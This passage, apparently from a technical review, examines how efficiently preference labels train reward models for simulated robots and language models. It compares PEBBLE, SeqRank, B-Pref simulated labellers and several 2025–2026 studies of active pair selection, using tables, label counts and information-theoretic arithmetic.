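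The method solved almost all of six new Meta-World tasks nearly every time, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets, so a 50,000-label budget would shrink to 2,500. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same reduced budgets. Halving the method's reduced budgets made little difference on three of the tasks.

These figures exclude the labels for the old tasks. Hejna and Sadigh used 10 old tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. A program computed these labels from known rewards, so they took no human time, but a developer would need old tasks with known rewards or some other source of labels. For example, the developer could take robots that have already learned the old tasks and label the behaviour of the one that learned to open windows as better at opening windows than any other robot's.

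Results were even better when the new task closely resembled the old ones. After the reward model had trained on ten other speeds, Cheetah learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 simulated labels. PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000 labels.

Four people who were familiar with robot learning also tried the method on Reacher, the two-jointed arm. Each gave 48 answers to train an arm with the new method and another 48 to train one with PEBBLE. The new method did better for all four. Its performance started to fall when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward. An answer with a 25% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.19 bits, so 48 such answers carry at most about 9 bits.

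One of these people also trained robot arms to close a window and a door. PEBBLE failed completely on the window but made some progress on the door, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward model rewarded the robot for taking hold of the handle first, which Hejna and Sadigh think may have hurt its performance.

They also tested arm-control policies trained in simulation on a real robot. When the task was to reach an unseen point, the arm stopped 5.6 to 6.1 centimetres away on average, compared with 10.5 to 12.9 for PEBBLE. That is a clear improvement, but still more than twice the 2.5 centimetres they had set as the limit for success.

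### Using recorded behaviour

All these systems generate new behaviour during training, which could be dangerous or slow on a real robot. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) takes both the queries and the training experience from existing recordings, so the robot tries nothing new until training is over.

The recordings don't have to show the desired behaviour. In one example, they contained only trips between random points in a maze. A person who wanted the robot to circle the maze anticlockwise compared short sections of these trips. No recording showed a full circuit, but the trained robot joined the preferred sections and kept circling.

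Before testing their method, Shin and colleagues checked whether standard collections of recordings were suitable for testing a reward model. They replaced every reward with zero or another constant. On many of the collections, the system trained this way did at least as well as one trained on the true rewards. If the recordings show skilled behaviour, a method that stays close to them can do well whatever the reward. A high score on such a task is therefore no evidence that the system learned anything from the labels. The reward mattered more when the recordings varied widely in quality or came from several tasks.

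### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Active selection did better in later experiments than in those of 2017, though the benefit still depended on the task. In PEBBLE's tests, choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice on Quadruped but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. Hejna and Sadigh found a benefit on some Meta-World tasks, especially opening a drawer, and none on others. Shin and colleagues compared two ways of estimating uncertainty and two ways of scoring pairs, and found that the simple combination used in 2017, disagreement among several reward models, worked best.

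Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated labellers, which can detect even tiny differences in reward, so a selection rule can do well in simulation by asking questions that a person could only guess at. Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to their users, for example because the only difference was a slight change in joint angles. They had to let people skip queries and mix in more random pairs to make the method usable. Bıyık and colleagues found the same problem with volume removal in 2019.

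### Several pairs from one answer

If a person prefers clip $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, they presumably prefer $A$ to $C$. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this to get extra pairs without asking the person about them. One version of their method, SeqRank, compares each new clip with the previous clip, and the other compares it with the best clip so far.

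Suppose five clips have true rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8 and 6. Comparing each new clip with the best so far takes four answers: 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1, 8 beats 5, and 8 beats 6. Since 8 beats 5, it must also beat 2 and 1, so the four answers rank six pairs. Comparing each clip with the previous one ranks only four pairs here, because no clip wins one comparison and loses another. Over many clips, the first method averages nearly 2 pairs per answer and the second about 1.4.

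Fully sorting a set of clips gives a preference for every possible pair. To sort 10 clips by binary insertion, the person compares each new clip with the middle clip of the sorted list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 25 comparisons and gives preferences for all 45 pairs.

As with the ranked responses for InstructGPT, the 45 pairs from a full ranking of ten clips are not independent answers, and together they carry at most 21.8 bits. A reward model that scores $A$ above $B$ and $B$ above $C$ already scores $A$ above $C$, so adding that pair to the training data gives more weight to earlier answers without adding evidence.

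The number of pairs put in order can even be a misleading measure of how much the answers reveal. When each new clip is compared with the best so far, the tenth clip has only a 10% chance of winning, so the answer is fairly predictable. Comparing ten clips this way takes nine answers, which establish the order of 14 pairs on average but give only 6.2 bits of information about the overall order. Nine comparisons between unused clips establish the order of only nine pairs but give 9 bits.

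Inferred pairs can also multiply mistakes. In the example with five clips, suppose the person wrongly chooses 5 over 8. The next comparison is then between 5 and 6. The person correctly chooses 6, and the software infers that 6 beats 8, which adds a second wrong label.

SeqRank nevertheless worked well with a simulated labeller that never made mistakes. Hwang and colleagues added it to the existing method Meta-Reward-Net and averaged ten runs per task. The first four rows of the table show the reward per attempt, and the last three show the percentage of successes.

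| Task | Labels | Ordinary pairs | Against previous clip | Against best so far | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 400 | 863 | 884 | 908 | 957 |
| Cheetah, running | 200 | 690 | 716 | 739 | 887 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 354 | 480 | 729 | 843 |
| Hopper, hopping | 4,000 | 26 | 37 | 100 | 274 |
| Opening a window | 1,000 | 56% | 66% | 71% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 20,000 | 65% | 72% | 90% | 100% |
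| Hammering a nail | 10,000 | 31% | 31% | 49% | 92% |

Comparing clips with the best one so far beat comparing ordinary pairs on all eleven tasks the researchers tried, which is unlikely to be chance. The size of the benefit is less certain because results varied a lot between runs, and only the differences for Quadruped and Hopper are clear on their own. They report an average improvement of 29% on the walking and running tasks, but nearly two thirds of that comes from Quadruped. The benefit may come from giving old answers extra weight, or from keeping a good clip in every comparison, which concentrates the questions on good behaviour.

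People may also find the questions easier, since each one after the first adds only one new clip. To give nine answers, they watch 10 different clips, compared with 18 for ordinary pairs. In a study with 35 people, average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5 for comparing with the best clip so far, 3.0 for comparing with the previous clip, and 2.2 for ordinary pairs.

Five of these people trained Cheetah from scratch with 200 answers. Cheetah's reward was 48% higher than with ordinary pairs when they compared each clip with the best so far, and 39% higher when they compared it with the previous clip. The other 30 people gave only 20 answers, to adjust models already trained on simulated labels. Both versions of SeqRank also beat ordinary pairs in that test.

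After 800 answers, a real robot arm succeeded at placing a block 34% of the time with ordinary pairs and 51% when each pair included the best clip so far.

### Asking which pair is easier

In an ordinary comparison, a person says which clip is better but not by how much. *Comparing Comparisons* (2024) proposes the distinguishability query, in which the person sees two pairs of clips and says which pair is easier to compare, then which clip in that pair is better.

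Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair is easier to judge when its reward gap is larger. Suppose one pair differs only by a metre of progress, and another only by a metre of clearance from a bystander. A person who finds the second pair easier probably cares more about clearance. Asking which pair is easier compares the two features directly, while asking only which option is better in each pair would reveal little about which feature matters more.

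In both approaches, the person looks at four clips and makes two choices, but with this method they never have to choose between the two clips in the harder pair. The method assumes that ease depends only on how much the person cares about the difference between the clips. If clearance is easier to see than progress, people will find the clearance pair easier whatever they prefer. The paper reports promising results on standard benchmarks.

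### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

A simulated labeller makes it practical to repeat an experiment ten times with 20,000 labels each. Most early work used one that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built less reliable versions:

- One draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry model.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
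- One skips a query when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- One calls a tie when the clips have nearly equal rewards.
- One is short-sighted and mostly judges the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last 10 steps carry about 65% of the weight.

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method were tested on two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, with budgets of 500 to 2,000 labels, and on two Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 10,000 to 20,000.

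Both methods often did badly when some answers were wrong. This is partly unavoidable, because an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so a system needs nearly twice as many answers. But the Bradley–Terry labeller also caused problems, even though it behaves exactly as the training loss assumes. Tien and colleagues later found something similar. Allowing for errors in training, by replacing each certain label with a 95% one, barely helped.

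On Quadruped, both methods learned more from a labeller that could call a tie or skip a query than from one that always picked the better clip. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips probably trains the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference, while a tie trains it to score them about equally.

The B-Pref experiments also suggest that a pair can be useful without producing a clear winner. On Quadruped, choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties than choosing pairs at random, yet the robot learned better. However, the simulated labeller recognised every tie correctly, whereas a person might guess.

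Each of these simulated labellers has only one fault at a time, and none of them models fatigue or a change of mind about the goal. They also can't reproduce the results for Ant and Enduro, where human answers taught the task better than the true reward did. Simulated results may therefore overstate accuracy and understate what people can contribute.

### Label counts side by side

Reward models need the fewest labels when much of what they would have to learn is supplied in advance. In the 2026 coffee study by Merker and colleagues, ten answers per task improved a reward based on a short list of features chosen beforehand. Reward models that learned their own features needed hundreds of labels for walking and thousands for most robot-arm tasks, unless they had first trained on related tasks. The people who taught robots with 50 to 200 answers were mostly researchers, and they usually judged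 the results by eye.

| Task | Labels | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robots | 700 each | Contractors, and a researcher for two tasks | Nearly matched the true reward | Christiano and colleagues |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Ranged from failure on Qbert to beating the true score on Enduro | Christiano and colleagues |
| Hopper, backflip | 900 | A researcher | Repeated backflips | Christiano and colleagues |
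| Hopper, backflip | 50 | A researcher | A backflip | Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* |
| Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped | 1,400 each | Simulated labeller | Matched the true reward | Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* |
| Cheetah at a set speed | About 100, plus 400,000 for other speeds | Simulated labeller | Learned the new speed | Hejna and Sadigh |
| Reacher | 48, plus 48,000 for other targets | Four people, and a simulated labeller for the other targets | Beat PEBBLE for all four people | Hejna and Sadigh |
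| Quadruped, best clip so far | 1,000 | Simulated labeller | Reward of 729, against 843 with the true reward | Hwang and colleagues |
| Opening a drawer, best clip so far | 20,000 | Simulated labeller | 90% success | Hwang and colleagues |
| Cheetah, best clip so far | 200 | Five people | Reward 48% higher than with ordinary pairs | Hwang and colleagues |

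## Choosing pairs for language models: where experiments disagree

In control tasks, choosing pairs by calculation helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. Results for language models differ more. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that fewer than 20,000 labels matched the results of 200,000. In April, another group reported that pairs chosen by calculation did no better than random ones. In these two studies and the three below, every label came from a reward model, a language model or a formula, not from people.

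### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model. Their simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scores both responses, then picks one at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the response it scored lower.

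Training used up to 200,000 prompts, with one label for each. The software handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks, attached to one shared reward model, each predict the outcome of every pair.
3. The software selects the pair with the highest variance among the predictions. This is the ensemble disagreement score described earlier.
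4. The simulated labeller picks one of the two responses.
5. The software adjusts the reward model and then the language model, and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The least disputed pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between these two would teach the reward model almost nothing. The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

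Asghari and colleagues used 1,000 new prompts to measure the win rate, which is how often the simulated labeller would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate of a conventional method that used 200,000.

They also project that a million labels would do as well as a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels,

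$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen to fit the results, and extended both curves. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for, so the projection is very sensitive to the fitted constants. A 10-fold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the conventional one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

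### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

In the conventional offline method, the original model wrote all the responses and the labeller judged them before the language model's training began. The new method labels on-policy responses, which the current model has just written, and also chooses which pairs to label, so either change could explain the saving.

Asghari and colleagues therefore tested a version that labels on-policy responses but picks two of the 16 at random. It did much better than offline training, and choosing the most disputed pair raised the win rate further. They show these differences in graphs but give no number for the effect of pair choice alone, so the tenfold saving can only be credited to all the changes combined.

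Fresh responses don't fully explain even the gap between offline training and the random on-policy version. The on-policy version also trains the language model on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16, while offline training uses random pairs.

The on-policy version also uses an "affirmative nudge", a small positive amount added to the language model's training signal for both responses in a pair. Before the nudge, the signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 73% chance gets +0.23 and the other gets −0.23. Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Training more slowly, or going back to a version from before the collapse, gave worse results than using the nudge. A developer who switches to fresh responses but leaves out the nudge may not save as many answers.

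A common compromise is to collect fresh responses only occasionally. The researchers also tested this, collecting new responses after every 25,600 labels. This did better than offline training, but the full method matched the 200,000-label result with fewer than 25,600 labels.

### Random pairs of fresh responses

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, set active selection a harder test by comparing it with random pairs of on-policy responses. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an implicit reward from how much more likely the model has become to write a response since training began:

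$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the current model's probability of writing response $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the starting model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.69. The loss is the same as a reward model's, with implicit rewards in place of scores.

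Their active rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's output is least certain, then selects from those the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward.

These experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges that supplied the labels ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Over the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In one of the clearest differences, with GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively selected ones.

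Active selection did give steadier results in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on harmlessness, random pairs lowered its average score on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while selected pairs left it almost unchanged. But each average covers only three runs, and the 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is roughly what you would get if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. When trained on general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method under one judge. Under another judge, a Llama model lost 9 points with selected pairs and gained 1 with random ones.

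These collapses also show that win rates can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run, the responses became shorter until the model returned nothing, yet its win rate had risen above 70%. The same judge had supplied the labels and measured the win rate. Asghari and colleagues also used one simulated labeller for both. Their published examples are sensible answers, but they report no independent benchmark.

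Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs did well because modern language models have already learned so much that a random sample of their responses is informative enough. The selection rule may also explain the result. When training begins, the model is identical to its starting version, so every implicit reward is zero and the second stage has no basis for choosing pairs. Later, a large gap means the model already strongly favours one response. If the judge agrees, the loss is already small and the label changes little. The researchers tested only this rule and acknowledge that others might do better.

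### Large gaps between responses from many models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing two of 30 responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The responses came from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

A judge model, Qwen 3 235B, rated each response separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, rather than comparing responses directly. The response with the higher average was labelled as preferred.

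The researchers tested each set of pairs in two ways. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on it with DPO and measured the average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. They also trained a separate reward model on it and measured the gain on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Before training, the benchmark average was 0.506 and the RewardBench 2 score was 0.290.

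| How the pair was chosen | Rating of preferred response | Rating of other response | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Large gap, from random draws (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
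| Large gap, from optimistic estimates (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers designed the two large-gap rules themselves. Both use an ensemble to estimate each response's reward and a margin of error. DRTS draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would be most likely to win if all the errors were in its favour.

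Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually, and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset built without active selection.

The advantage for reward models may not be real. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept those that did best on the benchmarks, while random selection had none to tune. When they repeated the two large-gap rules five times, the average gains for fine-tuning were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. For reward models the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. The repeats may have used settings tuned for fine-tuning, which could explain part of the drop.

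Much of the advantage of large-gap pairs in fine-tuning also seems to depend on DPO. With another training method, IPO, random pairs produced a gain of 0.123, and the two large-gap rules produced gains of 0.158 and 0.126. With a third, SimPO, the gains were 0.166 for random pairs and 0.181 and 0.175 for the large-gap rules, but repeated runs varied by about as much as those differences. Large-gap pairs still reached their best results with fewer labels under both methods.

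The label counts also leave out the preference data used to train an existing reward model, whose features the ensemble used to choose pairs. A developer working in a new language or a specialist field might not have such a model to start from.

### The best fine-tuning result used no labels

DeltaQwen gave the largest gain in fine-tuning without querying the judge. It pairs responses from two Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and treats the larger model's response as the better one.

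Its preferred responses had about the same average rating as those in the random pairs (4.55 against 4.52), but its rejected responses were clearly worse (2.92 against 3.56). This suggests that the gap between preferred and rejected responses itself helps fine-tuning, and that better preferred responses aren't the whole explanation.

The same pairs produced the worst reward model in the table. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. The labels are also completely confounded with authorship, because one model wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes the two models therefore predicts the label perfectly. A reward model could learn to recognise the larger model's style while learning little about how to rank two responses from any other source.

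### Moderate gaps for reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, looked only at reward models and recommended moderate gaps. They tested eight selection rules using prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and existing reward models as labellers. Each prompt had ten responses, all from the same language model.

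They favour applying D-optimal design to the last layer of the reward model because it avoids both pairs of near-identical responses and pairs with a predictable winner.

Each reward model ranked 500 new responses to a prompt, and the researchers checked its order and top choice against the labeller's scores. Models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design learned faster and varied less between runs than models trained on pairs chosen in other ways, which included taking the pairs closest to 50/50 and taking those with the largest predicted gaps.

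D-optimal design also worked better with smaller batches, in tests of batches from 125 to 1,000 labels. The researchers trained only a small network on frozen features, which takes a few minutes for 10,000 labels. Frequent retraining would take much more computation if the whole language model had to be updated.

### A tournament with 100 items

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report that choosing close pairs greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but they did not test this on a language model. They simulated 100 abstract items, each with a true score, and tried to recover the scores from comparisons. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, prefers pairs whose predicted outcome is near 50/50, an idea taken from chess tournaments that match players with similar results.

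They found that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 answers to overtake Swiss InfoGain. They report that Swiss InfoGain itself needed about 550 answers in one experiment and just under 2,500 in another. The larger number is more plausible, because the simulated answers are so noisy that 550 of them could produce a correlation with the true scores of about 0.89 at best, and the reported correlation is above 0.96.

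The choice of pairs can't explain even a sevenfold saving in answers. In the simulation, an item that scores 400 points higher than another has about a 90% chance of beating it, and the scores have a standard deviation of 200. Ignoring ties, a random pair provides on average about two thirds as much information as a perfectly matched one, so choosing only perfectly matched pairs should save about a third of the answers. The rest of the saving probably comes from differences in how the methods turn answers into scores.

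The result is weak evidence about reward models because the simulation estimates a separate score for each item instead of learning from features that the items share.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | Baseline | Candidates | Selection rule | Outcome measured | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline labels, and random on-policy pairs | 16 responses from the current model | Most disputed outcome | Win rate | Large reward model |
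| Oh and colleagues | Random on-policy pairs | Responses from the current model | Uncertain prompts, then large implicit gaps | Win rate and general benchmarks | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs from the same pool | Responses from 30 models | Several, including large gaps | Benchmarks for language models and reward models | Ratings from a judge model |
| Shen and colleagues | Other selection rules | 10 responses from one model | D-optimal design | Ranking and best of 500 | Existing reward models |
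| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Random pairs | 100 abstract items | Outcomes near 50/50 | Correlation with true scores | Formula |

The first two studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline labels, while the random-selection baseline used by Oh and colleagues already had fresh responses.

The rest could come from the training method. Asghari and colleagues use each label to improve a reward model, which can then score many other responses. In DPO, a label trains the language model only on the two responses in the pair. The DeepMind group also tried training without a reward model, but couldn't make it competitive with their on-policy method.

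The candidate pool also matters. InfoMax is close to the rule that Asghari and colleagues used, since both select comparisons whose outcome is hardest to predict from current knowledge. Yet in *ActiveUltraFeedback* it was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about as good as random for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues found that it kept choosing responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality made them hard to predict. Its preferred responses had an average rating of only 3.67, so DPO was training the language model to imitate mediocre text. This can't happen in the same way when the current model writes all 16 candidates.

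Large-gap selection depends on the pool even more. When the researchers restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, the gain from fine-tuning fell from 0.112 to 0.017, less than the gain from random pairs drawn from the full pool. Good models rarely write responses bad enough to create a large gap. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models kept most of the benefit, with a gain of 0.090.

### Why large gaps can help fine-tuning

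In theory, a comparison between responses with similar rewards is more informative, other things being equal, meaning that the answer helps determine the reward more precisely. But fine-tuning with DPO also uses the pair as an example of what to write and what to avoid, which the theory doesn't account for.

When DPO begins, all implicit rewards are zero, so every label pushes the language model towards the chosen response with the same strength in the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true reward gap is 0.2, about 55 labels in 100 favour the better response and 45 favour the worse one, a net push of 10 labels in the right direction. If the gap is 3, the split is about 95 to 5, a net push of 90. On average, a label on the large-gap pair therefore pushes the model towards the better response nine times as strongly.

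Fisher information ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. If the feature difference within each pair is the same size, an answer about the close pair is 5.5 times as informative as an answer about the other pair.

A tiny difference between two of the judge's ratings in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is weak evidence that one response is better, even though the judge doesn't answer at random. In a check on existing pairs, its ratings agreed with the dataset's original preference 77% of the time.

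The same arithmetic applies to a reward model early in training, since its loss has the same form. But developers use reward models to choose between responses that may be close in quality, so training also requires evidence about small differences. That may be why Shen and colleagues found that pairs with moderate gaps worked better than pairs with the largest gaps, and why large gaps had no clear advantage over random pairs in the repeated reward-model runs.

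When large-gap selection picks a pair whose answer the software can already predict, asking a person adds little. Most of the benefit then comes from finding a good training example, and DeltaQwen shows that this can work without any labels. The drop from 60,000 pairs to 10,000 is therefore partly a saving in training examples, which a developer might achieve without asking people about those pairs.

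The method of Asghari and colleagues asks the labeller about the most disputed pair to improve the reward model. It then trains the language model on that pair and, without further labels, on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Standard DPO has to use the same pair for both purposes.

### What selection costs

In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, one cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. Active selection didn't reliably save any labels in these experiments, so the extra time brought little benefit. Three more minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved even one comparison of long responses, which took annotators about seven minutes in the text-span study described earlier.

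Other methods use most of their extra computing to generate responses that nobody labels. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that their selection loop took 32 GPU-hours, compared with 600 to generate all the responses. (Judging all the responses took another 600, but in practice the judge would need to see only the selected pairs.) Labelling 10,000 selected pairs from a pool of 30 models requires 300,000 responses, while labelling 60,000 random pairs requires 120,000. Selection therefore saves 50,000 labels but requires 180,000 more responses. The ten-model pool would require only 100,000 responses, though the researchers tested it on the full set of prompts, not on 10,000.

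Choosing the pair added little computation to on-policy training in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. Their random-pair version also generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the extra networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

### Simulated answers and human effort

With human labels, the savings could be larger or smaller. The simulated labeller in the DeepMind experiment makes mistakes at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge's choices matched human choices only 63% of the time on one benchmark, so the pairs that work best with the judge's labels may not be the ones that teach a model most about human preferences.

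Disputed pairs of text may be easier for people to tell apart than disputed pairs of robot clips, which often looked identical to Hejna and Sadigh's users. The difference between "positive" and "Neutral", for example, is obvious. But disputed pairs of text may take longer to read. In another DeepMind example, about a 1933 order on gold, the least disputed responses were each a single sentence with almost the same wording, while one of the most disputed was a multi-part explanation with several bullet points.

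Zhao and Jun's test on real human preferences, described earlier, is closer to the evidence a developer would need, but they didn't use the resulting reward to train a language model. In a direct test, people would label both random and selected pairs of on-policy responses, with their time recorded, and other people would judge the resulting language models.
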